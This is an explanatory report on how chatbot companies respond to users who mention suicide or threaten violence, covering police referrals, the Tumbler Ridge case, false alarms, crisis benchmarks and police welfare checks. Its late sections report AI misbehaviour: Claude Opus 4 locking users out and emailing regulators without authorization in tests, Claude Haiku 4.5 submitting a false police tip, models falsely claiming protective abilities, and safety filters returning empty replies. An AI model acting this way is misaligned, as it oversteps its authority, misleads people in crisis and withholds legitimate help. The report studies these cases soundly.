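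A report about an image can also uncover abuse that no platform could see. Seto, Hanson and Babchishin (2011) pooled studies of men caught for online sexual offenses, mostly involving abuse images. About one in eight had an official record of an earlier in-person offense against a victim. In the few studies that asked the men themselves, about 55% admitted to one. Those men were often in treatment and may not be typical, but even at one in eight, the reports are far more valuable than a count of illegal files would suggest.

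Researchers might be able to use changes in European law to estimate how many children the police would miss without scanning. In December 2020, EU privacy rules began to prohibit companies from scanning private messages. Reports about users in the EU fell by about 58% before a temporary exemption took effect the following year, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Germany's total for 2021 still rose by 41%, so the drop was either uneven across countries or short-lived in Germany. No study appears to have compared how many children the police identified before, during and after the prohibition in countries that lost many reports and in countries that lost few.

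The exemption lapsed on April 3, 2026. The BKA had warned of a drastic drop in reports, and the BDK, a German detectives' union, argued that the decisive leads come from private messages, mailboxes and cloud storage. Meister reported in June that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had said they would keep scanning on other legal grounds, so that figure doesn't show that scanning is unnecessary.

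## What chatbot companies do about suicide and threats, and what they disclose

US law requires platforms to report child abuse material once they know of it, but no comparable federal law applies when a chatbot user talks about suicide or threatens to kill someone. Chatbot companies therefore write most of their own rules for these cases, and they publish very little about the results.

### From a helpline number to a police referral

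The mildest and most common response is to give a helpline number. In a survey of the industry, Partnership on AI found that some chatbots also use techniques from therapy, such as grounding, in which a distressed person concentrates on what they can see, hear and touch. The survey draws on a March 2026 workshop with AI companies, clinicians and people who have been through such crises.

Companies disagree about whether a chatbot should continue a conversation when a user mentions suicide. Under policies published by early 2026, ChatGPT would reply with sympathy and point to professional help, and Claude would keep talking while a classifier put up a banner with crisis contacts. If a message was very likely to be about suicide, Google's Gemini would redirect the user to crisis resources and stop there. Meta publishes a safety model that recognizes messages about suicide, but developers who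 build on Meta's language models decide whether to use it, so the response depends on the app. Character.AI barred all under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, whether or not they had shown distress.

Nobody knows which of these approaches works best. Partnership on AI lists measuring "outcomes that actually matter" among the industry's unsolved problems.

Other responses bring in someone the user knows. OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's, and may notify them by email, text or push notification if software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The parents don't see the conversation. Instagram began sending similar alerts in 2026, according to *ChatGPT Adds ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature to Send Alerts When Conversations Get Dangerous*. Adults who use OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature choose who is alerted, but a teenager's alerts go to the linked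 parent. If that parent is the reason for the distress, even an accurate alert could make things worse.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process with more stages for threats of violence. Software looks for warning signs in what users write and how they behave. A trained reviewer reads the flagged message in context and can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. If the investigators see an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. Users can appeal against a ban but not against a police referral, which OpenAI couldn't take back.

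In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on hurting another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Since July, OpenAI has also told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

### Police for threats, privacy for suicide

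In August 2025, OpenAI said that it might refer imminent threats against others to the police but that it was not referring self-harm cases, for privacy reasons. But the next month its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, would contact the authorities.

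OpenAI's April 2026 description of its rules includes alerting parents but not contacting the authorities, and it mentions the police only for harm to others. For adults, the main change in 2026 was Trusted Contact, which is optional. OpenAI therefore still seems to handle suicide and violence differently.

There are good reasons to treat threats and suicide risk differently. The target of a threat usually doesn't know about it and hasn't agreed to run the risk, so a call to the police may be their only protection. A suicidal user may be the only person in danger, and would also be the one harmed if a police visit went badly. If users learned that mentioning suicide could bring the police, many would stop mentioning it.

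But the two kinds of case overlap, because some people who threaten others also want to die. In both cases that OpenAI cites as successes, the man had also written about killing himself. So the police do visit some suicidal users, and they arrive expecting violence.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account, and about a dozen employees reviewed it. Some recommended telling the police. The company's leaders overruled them because the conversations did not meet OpenAI's threshold for a referral, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI banned the account and alerted nobody outside the company. In February 2026, the user killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in Canada's deadliest school shooting since 1989.

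Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government on February 26, two days after a meeting with its ministers. O'Leary (2026) wrote that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account. The company had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone may be about to commit violence without having told ChatGPT the target, the means and the timing. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account.

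The letter also disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary promised to improve that system, set up direct contacts with the Canadian police and periodically review the detection software's thresholds. Altman apologized to the town in April. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rolls Out ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature as Safety Measure* (2026) notes that families of victims have sued the company.

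OpenAI banned the attacker's account in the Tumbler Ridge case, so even the best-known example of an AI company failing to act involved an intervention. A ban stops someone from using that account to plan an attack, but it also stops the company from seeing what they write next. The intervention in the Tarasoff case had a similar drawback, because it ended the student's therapy.

Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have received the messages about eight months before the attack, and OpenAI's leaders had seen no imminent plan in them. Officers might have found a reason to step in, or found nothing and left.

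A referral could still have been the right decision even if it wasn't certain to work. With even a 5% chance of preventing the attack, it would have saved 0.4 lives on average, which would justify many unpleasant visits. The number of visits needed depends on how many other accounts looked just as worrying in June 2025. Sending the police to all of them would be an easy choice if there were ten, but if there were 10,000, saving the same 0.4 lives would take 10,000 visits, some of which could end badly. OpenAI hasn't published this number, so outsiders can't tell whether its old threshold was unreasonable.

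O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", so at least some of the loosening probably came before the shooting. If it did, OpenAI might have caught the account by reviewing its recent bans under the new criteria. The letter's commitments don't include such reviews in future.

This is a judgment-call case because the staff disagreed. Mass shootings are far too rare to study by comparing strict and lenient reviewers, but that comparison might work for more common outcomes, such as arrests for violence or hospital stays.

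### The two cases OpenAI cites

OpenAI claims its police referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo found that the company supports this claim with links to two news reports, one about a man in Florida and one about a man in Brazil.

The Florida case is more convincing. In March 2026, a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a breakup, and he soon described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May. When officers checked on the woman, she told them she had ended the relationship by phone because she was afraid of his reaction. He had been harassing her ever since from a series of phone numbers.

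The police arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, in a deal that gave him eight years' probation and no prison. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* (2026) adds that he must wear an electronic monitor for two years.

The referral had a real benefit because it brought the police to a woman whom a man was already stalking, even though it remains unknown whether he would have killed her. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he had told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but that his lawyer later said he owned no guns.

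In Brazil, a 36-year-old farmer had exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking other people and then dying himself. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The police believed he meant to kill the boy by June 20 and arrested him on June 19. They found a knotted rope and four bottles of unidentified substances on his property. *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), a BBC report published by Teletica, quotes a police official as saying that everything the platform had provided "was corroborated".

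The man denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer argues that he was just talking nonsense to a chatbot. A court released him after 54 days because the investigation was taking too long, but he must wear an electronic tag and may not contact the boy or the boy's mother. By mid-September prosecutors had not charged him, and the police were still waiting for tests on what they had seized. Brazilian law normally treats a crime as committed only once someone starts to carry it out.

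The evidence made public so far isn't enough to tell whether the plan was real. If it was, the referral may have saved the child's life, which would far outweigh the father's 54 days in jail, but if it wasn't, an innocent man spent that time in custody. Even so, the AI-written summary in OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026) credits the report with preventing potential harm, and the AI-written summary in OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) makes a similar claim.

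In both cases, the police received only what the man had typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian man's lawyer has objected to this, with some justification. A threat typed during role-play, or in answer to a leading question, can look much worse without the replies. But the replies might also show that the chatbot tried and failed to calm the user down, which would make the threat more worrying.

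### False alarms and doubtful cases

The clearest documented false alarm involves Anthropic. On November 24, 2026, a man in his 40s near Seoul told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight. Anthropic passed his message and user information to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. Officers went to his home on December 2, with a tactical unit standing by. He told them that Claude's answers had annoyed him and that he had been swearing at it as a joke, as 김 (2026) reported in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*. The police found nothing dangerous and closed the case, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

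No report suggests that anyone was hurt, but the man went through a frightening visit. The officers arrived eight days after the message, which would have been too late to stop somebody who really was about to post a bomb.

Another Anthropic report led Florida deputies to arrest a woman at her home. She had allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, according to Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) reports that she had also mentioned getting a new gun and that she faces a felony charge. A threat against a named target from someone with a new gun is hard to ignore. But people who use a chatbot as a diary will write things they would never say aloud, and their words alone may not show whether they are serious.

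Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two Anthropic reports to the police within six weeks and objected that the company had published no threshold for either. One concerned a user in San Francisco who had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic has therefore had to judge a threat against itself in at least two cases, this one and the Korean case. It is entitled to protect its staff, but without a published threshold nobody can check whether it takes threats against strangers as seriously.

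A case in France is harder to classify. A 37-year-old man in Strasbourg asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI alerted the French authorities, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had alerted the FBI. A tactical police unit arrested the man on April 3, 2026, and found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems and was hospitalized involuntarily after his release from custody, according to Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg*.

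This was probably a false alarm about murder, but it may have been correct as a sign that a man was seriously ill. He may not have ended up better off, since he reached the hospital through an armed arrest, and the Allegheny findings are a reason not to assume that involuntary hospitalization helps.

We can't tell from these cases how often referrals go wrong, because arrests and tactical units make the news, while visits that end with an apology or a grateful family rarely do.

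### More than 200 referrals, with no breakdown

OpenAI could at least partly answer the question about frequency, but it gave almost no detail about the more than 200 police referrals it reported for July to September 2026. Rijo points out that the company did not disclose which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The two cases OpenAI cited can't be among the 200, because police made the arrests in those cases in May and June.

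OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It will include anonymized examples and "relevant data", but the company hasn't committed to publishing the number of referrals by country, the number of banned accounts or any error rates.

A company's report on its referrals to police would be more useful if it included what the police concluded in each case and whether the person later hurt anyone or attempted suicide. A count of arrests would not be enough. If 40 of 200 referrals led to arrests, the other 160 could include people who were joking, people whom a police visit stopped in time and people the police never found. The report would also need to cover users whom reviewers considered referring but didn't, such as the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

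Alerts to parents and trusted contacts are gentler than police referrals, but they need the same scrutiny. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people it has alerted, or how often they found that nothing was wrong. These alerts may well outnumber police referrals, and a survey of the people who received them would be fairly easy to run.

### Small error rates at a large scale

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. By February 2026, it had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week had such conversations.

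If OpenAI dropped its privacy rule and began referring suicidal users to the police, wrongly referring just 0.1% of them would mean 1,350 wrongful referrals a week, or about 70,000 a year. That is about 190 a day, nearly as many as all the police referrals OpenAI reported for three months.

Human review would prevent some of these mistakes, but people could read only a small part of the material. Reviewing 1.35 million users a week, at five minutes each, would take about 2,800 full-time reviewers. Software therefore has to filter out most cases before anyone sees them, and some of those cases will involve people in danger.

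Even perfect detection of suicidal conversations would not identify the people who are about to die. If ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the general rate of about one in 10,000 a year, roughly 1,700 of them do so each week. Even if all of them showed explicit signs of suicide risk in that week's conversations, they would be only about one in 800 of the users who showed such signs. Suicide attempts are perhaps twenty times as common as deaths, so on the same assumption, about one in 40 of those users would attempt suicide that week.

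Those figures are a reason not to send the police to everyone in the group. But about 90,000 users a year would die by suicide at that rate, so a change to ChatGPT's replies that prevented just 1% of those deaths would save 900 lives a year without any police visits.

### Whether the law should require reports

Most of the rules now in force concern helplines. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, to refer those users to a crisis service and to publish the procedure. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state each year how many of these referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue. The law doesn't require a company to contact parents or the police.

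US law on stored communications allows but doesn't require a provider to give messages to the authorities in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to inform the authorities if they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It isn't clear that a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content. Partnership on AI warns that rules may conflict between jurisdictions and that some may not be based on evidence.

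After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers pressed OpenAI for changes, and the company agreed to several. These promises are voluntary, so they bind only OpenAI, which can drop them later. But if courts hearing the families' lawsuits held that OpenAI owed the victims a warning, other chatbot companies might face a similar duty without a new statute, as therapists in California did after Tarasoff.

Supporters of a legal duty can point to how OpenAI made its decision in 2025. Some staff who had read the conversations wanted to tell the police, but executives, whose company depends on its users' trust, overruled them in private. A law would give such employees something to appeal to. But many lawmakers would probably limit the duty to credible and imminent threats, and such a duty might have changed nothing in this case, because OpenAI had judged the threat to be neither.

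A broader duty to report would have covered the account and an unknown number of others. If companies faced fines only for the threats they missed, they would report when in doubt, as platforms already do with child abuse material. Some users would then stop confiding in the chatbot. There is weak evidence that therapists' duty to warn increased homicides, which is one reason to take that risk seriously.

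Altman has argued that conversations with AI deserve the kind of protection that people have with a doctor or a lawyer. The comparison supports only limited confidentiality, since many therapists have a duty to warn. A therapist also knows the patient and can ask another question before deciding, while an OpenAI reviewer has only the text. Once a report has passed through the FBI to a police force in another country, the company cannot control whether the police send two officers to knock or a tactical unit.

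Lawmakers could start by requiring companies to publish what happens after their referrals. This would not lead to more police visits to people's homes, and it would provide the data needed to predict whether a duty to report would protect more people than it harmed.

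## Scripted tests of language models in emergencies

Most public evidence on how chatbots handle a crisis comes from scripted tests, because chatbot companies publish little about what happens after their interventions. Researchers write or simulate messages from an imaginary person in trouble, send them to a language model and grade the replies. They can test thousands of conversations this way without putting anyone at risk. But nobody in a real crisis receives the replies, so the grades depend entirely on what the researchers think a good reply looks like.

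### From 30 questions to 718 conversations

In an early test from RAND, published in August 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues used 30 questions about suicide, from requests for statistics to requests for dangerous information. Thirteen clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each one directly, and the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every question 100 times. No chatbot directly answered the riskiest questions. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones, while Gemini often declined even to give public statistics. Because the list included harmless questions, the researchers could identify chatbots that were too cautious as well as those that were too helpful.

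*Beyond Simulations* (2026), by the maker of the mental health chatbot Ash, used what appears to be the same list and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 models answered more directly than Ash. It also used prompts designed to draw out harmful content. GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 12% of those about suicide and self-harm, GPT-5.1 to 44%, GPT-5.2 to 29% and Ash to 0.4%. Ash's maker stood to benefit from that result, and a chatbot that refused every request would have scored 0%.

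*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) is a much more detailed test. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of its 718 conversations. For each conversation, a language model drafted a rubric of 6 to 20 things a good reply should do, and a clinician revised it and gave each item a weight. A model's score is the weighted share of items that its final reply achieves. Three other language models grade the replies by majority vote. On a sample of 75 conversations, they agreed with the individual clinicians more often than the clinicians agreed with one another.

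Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest of the 25 models, at 88.4%. The median was 71.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick, which was also one of the three graders, came last with 41.2%. Most models avoided harmful suggestions but were much worse at calming the user. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it still missed at least one checklist item about directing the user to help. This is probably the research Nix reported in TIME.

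Most of the conversations in that 35.3% still offered some route to human help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of them and found that 94.5% did so, and that 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. The 5.5% that offered none amount to about 2% of all the conversations in which a model recognized the crisis. The usual problem was incomplete or overly general advice, such as a suggestion to see a therapist when the clinician wanted a specific crisis service.

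### Why an unneeded referral costs nothing

A model could end every reply in DistressBench with a helpline number and barely lower its score. The clinicians wrote every script as a case of distress, and 714 of the 718 rubrics include an item about pointing to help. The scripts include 40 about fear of death, 21 about grief and 21 about loneliness. Some of these imaginary users might well want a crisis line, but others might feel that the chatbot was getting rid of them. The items that come closest to penalizing this are about not shaming or "nannying" the user, and the median model already satisfies 98.2% of them.

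Grading only the final reply adds to the problem because it rewards repetition. In about a fifth of the longer conversations among the 200, the model had mentioned a way to get help earlier but lost the points because it did not repeat it at the end. The rule has some justification, since a person in danger may need a helpline number at the end, but someone who has just turned down a helpline may not want to hear about it again two messages later.

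Longer replies also tend to score higher. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and it fell from first place to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. That adjustment may be too harsh, because a useful safety plan takes space, but probably few people in a crisis want to read 747 words.

The models may have been right to leave out some of the referrals. Rein and colleagues showed models their own failed replies next to replies that met the missing item, without saying which was which. The models usually preferred their own. When the missing item was about pointing to help, they explicitly defended leaving it out in 39.4% of their explanations. Models may favor their own style, and they were more willing to accept the alternative when another model had written it. But the experiment doesn't show whether the clinicians or the models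 judged any particular referral better.

DistressBench penalizes one crude kind of overreaction, blocking a reply entirely, by giving empty replies a score of zero. A test that checked only for harmful content would have counted them as safe. One model's safety filter returned empty replies in 7.5% of conversations, including 34.2% of those in which the user was becoming more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

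Other tests also treat a referral mainly as something to reward. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) requires a model to move from ordinary support to urgent intervention or referral once the risk passes a set threshold, and responses need to include local crisis resources to earn the higher marks on its five-point scale. This can catch a model that refers too late, but it does little to identify one that refers everybody unless the test also includes people below the threshold.

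Tests that count a referral to support as a success can also pass harmful replies. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models. The newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide outright, but many replies urged the user to seek support and then helped with a farewell note. GeekWire describes a benchmark called mPACT, from the AI safety company Mpathic, in which clinicians grade replies, recording both helpful and harmful behavior within the same reply.

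Some models claim protective abilities they don't have. In *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026), a Llama model did this in every session of the first phase and never referred the user to a hotline. Such a false claim could be worse than an unneeded referral, because a person who thinks help is already on its way may stop looking for it.

### Tests that count both errors

The clearest example of a test that scores both missed emergencies and false alarms comes from weather warnings. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) replayed real US National Weather Service alerts to a language model, along with 32 cases with no active alert. When the model could see the alerts, it never told a user that conditions were calm during one, with either a neutral prompt or a carefully written one. But in the 32 cases without an alert, it raised some alarm in 28 with the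 neutral prompt and in none with the careful prompt. A test that included only real emergencies would not have shown this difference.

*Beyond the Flag* (2026) tested how accurately software rates the suicide risk in a statement, counting both overestimates and underestimates as errors. A moderation tool identified high-risk Reddit posts well, with an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and 1 is perfect). On statements written by clinicians, its score fell to about 0.4 because it rated too many lower-risk statements as high-risk. Language models with a suitable prompt agreed closely with the correct ratings. According to the paper, nearly everyone posting in a crisis forum is at some risk, so the useful question is what level of response each person needs.

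These tests measure how well models rate risk, but a model that rates risk well may still reply badly. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) comes closer to testing replies. It counts refusals and mentions of 988, the American crisis line, separately for crisis, elevated and standard messages. A high count for standard messages would be a sign of needless referrals.

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd and Vaz, 2025) found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as a user gave more signs of risk, which is the opposite of what clinicians recommend. A reply that doesn't invite further conversation can leave the person feeling dismissed, even if it contains a good referral.

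Saltz and Leibowicz describe a common method called QPR, for "question, persuade, refer", in which ordinary people learn to ask someone directly about suicide, encourage them to accept help and only then direct them to it. One of the people they consulted wondered whether chatbots could play this role. *K-Bench* (2026) tests something similar by grading whether a model recognizes the risk, finds out more and responds proportionately. Giving models more time to reason did not improve their average performance.

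K-Bench also shows why excessive responses are hard to grade. The clinicians agreed fairly well on whether a risk was present but less well on whether it was low, high or imminent. If experts can't agree on how serious a case is, they won't agree on whether a referral was excessive. A benchmark with one correct answer for each conversation hides these judgment-call cases.

No crisis benchmark published by December 2026 appears to deduct points for a referral that the user had already declined, or for one that cut short a useful conversation. Clinicians could build such a benchmark without much difficulty by writing pairs of conversations that begin alike, until one user reveals a suicide plan and the other explains that they are writing a eulogy. A model would have to treat the two differently to get full marks. The test would still not cover alerts to parents or the police, which come from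 the company's wider system rather than the model.

### Do models lean towards doing nothing?

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. To measure it, researchers describe the same dilemma twice and change what happens by default. In one example, a driver has hit a deer and left it badly injured and suffering. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer yes to asking and no to objecting. Someone who answers no both times chooses to let the deer live in the first version and die in the second, so they are just choosing not to interfere.

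Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans and found a stronger omission bias in the models. In another experiment, most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) argues that this kind of lean partly reflects the order and wording of the answers. That would affect the finding about "no" answers more than the one about omission bias. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused both biases.

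In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) repeated the paired test on 13 models with 218 dilemmas. For some of these models, the table shows the share of dilemmas in which the model chose inaction both times, action both times, or the same outcome both times.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
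| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

The models do not all share the same bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned clearly towards inaction, while Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards action. The rates would be lower for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues picked ones likely to bring the bias out. They didn't test people, so their results can't show whether newer models are still more biased than humans. They also left out the strongest models of late 2026.

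How the models were asked for a decision made a large difference. On average, the eight main models chose inaction both times in 30% of cases. This fell to 14% when they reasoned before answering, though the rate of choosing action both times rose from 6% to 14%. When the models gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, the rate of choosing inaction both times rose to 40%. A developer who adds this step as a precaution might therefore make the system more passive.

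This does not show that chatbots refer too few people in a crisis. Answering no in the deer dilemma leaves things as they are, but companies train chatbots to give a helpline number when a user mentions suicide. Giving the number may therefore be the easy default for a chatbot, and continuing the conversation without it may be the bolder choice.

A paired test could present the same crisis in two versions. In one, an imaginary user asks whether to call the police about a suicidal friend. In the other, a user describes the same friend, adds that the friend's brother is about to call the police, and asks whether to stop him. If a model advised against interfering both times, the police would come only in the second version, even though the friend's condition is the same. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

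*Act or Escalate?* (2026) studied a more practical version of the choice, in which a model can either act on its own prediction or pass the decision on. The confidence at which models were willing to act varied widely, differing by 38 percentage points even between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, which belong to the same family. The models' decisions came close to the best possible when the researchers stated how harmful each kind of error was and gave the models time to reason. This is encouraging, but the tasks were simple predictions with two possible outcomes, and the harm from each error was known. When the decision is whether to send police to a suicidal person, nobody yet knows that harm well enough to state it.

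### Models that contact outsiders themselves

In most of these systems, a person decides whether to involve anyone outside the conversation. A model that can send emails or fill in web forms could contact outsiders without a person's approval. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model had such tools and instructions to take initiative, and found evidence of serious wrongdoing. It often acted drastically, sometimes by locking people out of computer systems or writing to the authorities and the press. In one test, it found what looked like faked safety data from a drug trial and emailed the US Food and Drug Administration.

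Anthropic warned that such reports could misfire if a model had incomplete or misleading information. In this test, the researchers had made up the fraud, so if the email had gone out, the regulator would have received a confident accusation about something that never happened.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since written rules against this. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should for now essentially rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization. Anthropic accepts that such a report could be justified in principle, but doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough yet. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, had a similar rule. A model could warn the user about imminent harm, but should never contact the authorities on its own initiative or threaten to. These rules don't stop the companies' own staff from reporting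 users to the police.

Anthropic's constitution also covers milder steps, such as referrals. If someone's life is at risk, Claude should point them to emergency services, even if the business running the app has instructed otherwise. But users who show no signs of risk can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help. The constitution therefore allows for unwanted referrals, while the scoring in most benchmarks does not account for them.

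The best-documented false report by a model was unrelated to suspected wrongdoing. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the page's form to say that it might have information about a case, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026).

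The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. If detectives had believed it, they could have wasted days on it and raised the hopes of a victim's family. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), 81 days after Claude sent the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in finding and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

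Claude was completing a practice task on a page where doing so meant contacting the police. It wasn't trying to report anyone, so a rule against whistleblowing would not have prevented this, and better judgment about danger wouldn't necessarily have helped. A more reliable safeguard is to stop a model from submitting real forms during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended action and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. The company has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

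## Case reports and interviews on police welfare checks and withheld disclosure

A real alert can bring police officers to someone's front door, an outcome that scripted tests miss because they end with the chatbot's reply. Such visits are routine for American police. In four of the five places that CJSF's *A Smarter Public Safety Model* covers, the most common type of incident was some kind of complaint or request for a welfare check.

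### What officers know and may do

A welfare check usually starts when a relative, neighbor or school employee calls 911. A dispatcher decides whom to send, and the officers know only what the dispatcher tells them and what they remember about the person. They can knock, but they normally need a warrant to go in. In *Case v. Montana* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that officers may enter without a warrant in an emergency if they have an "objectively reasonable basis for believing" that someone inside is seriously injured or about to be.

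In 2021, William Case told his former girlfriend by phone that he was going to kill himself, and that he would shoot the police if she called them. She heard a pop and then silence, so she called 911. Through the windows, officers saw an empty holster and what looked like a suicide note. About 40 minutes after arriving, they went in with long guns and a shield. Case, who was hiding in a closet, threw open its curtain while holding something that looked like a gun, and an officer shot him in the abdomen. He recovered, and a jury convicted him of assaulting an officer.

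Case argued that the officers had created the danger by coming in, and that nothing would have happened if they had left him alone. The Court replied that he might already have shot himself or been about to. That reply settles whether the entry was lawful, but not whether it left him better off, because he might or might not have killed himself that night without the officers.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the ruling but warned that police can make such a crisis worse, and suggested that officers might first try talking by phone or through a relative. She cited a Washington Post count of 178 cases, over two years, in which police shot and killed the people they had come to help. The officers in Montana had a witness, knew Case's history and could look through his windows, while a chatbot company might have only a few typed sentences to pass on. The ruling doesn't settle whether those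 would justify entering a home.

*Warrantless Entry Under Community Caretaker Doctrine Permissible in Noncriminal Mental Health Emergency* (2026) notes that under the Montana court's earlier decision in the same case, police need probable cause once a welfare check becomes a seizure, such as when they take the person away. In Illinois, any officer who believes that someone is likely to hurt themselves or others can take them to a hospital, where medical staff decide whether to keep them. Chicago police did this 1,764 times in 2023 and 2,319 times in 2024, according to MindSite News' *Shadow Arrests*, and no state agency tracks what happens to these people afterwards.

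Janette Bass, one of the people Chicago police took to a hospital, had repeatedly called them about men entering her apartment. In 2019, she argued with a sergeant who refused to add to her report. He asked whether she was in crisis, and she answered, "Because of you." He called an ambulance, chased her when she fled, threw her to the ground and handcuffed her. She recalls spending a couple of days in a hospital against her will. The sergeant later testified that he had believed she was suicidal, though he had never asked her whether she was. The city settled her lawsuit for $332,500. The sergeant's body camera recorded the visit, so the evidence for what happened there is stronger than memory alone.

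In January 2024, Kabira Yakini of Louisville, Kentucky, said in a live Facebook video that she wished she and her children could leave this earth painlessly. She told MindSite News that she was letting off steam, but a viewer took it as a plan (*Police Often Use Force on Black People*, 2025). She told the officers who came that she was fine and would go to a hospital with her sister, who was on her way. They forced their way in, and one threw her to the ground, banging her head.

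Louisville has a team of clinicians who respond to some crisis calls without police. Yakini later learned that her case wasn't eligible because someone else had made the call. A call from a school or a chatbot company would be ineligible for the same reason, so an automated alert might bring the police even in a city with a gentler alternative.

### Counts without a denominator

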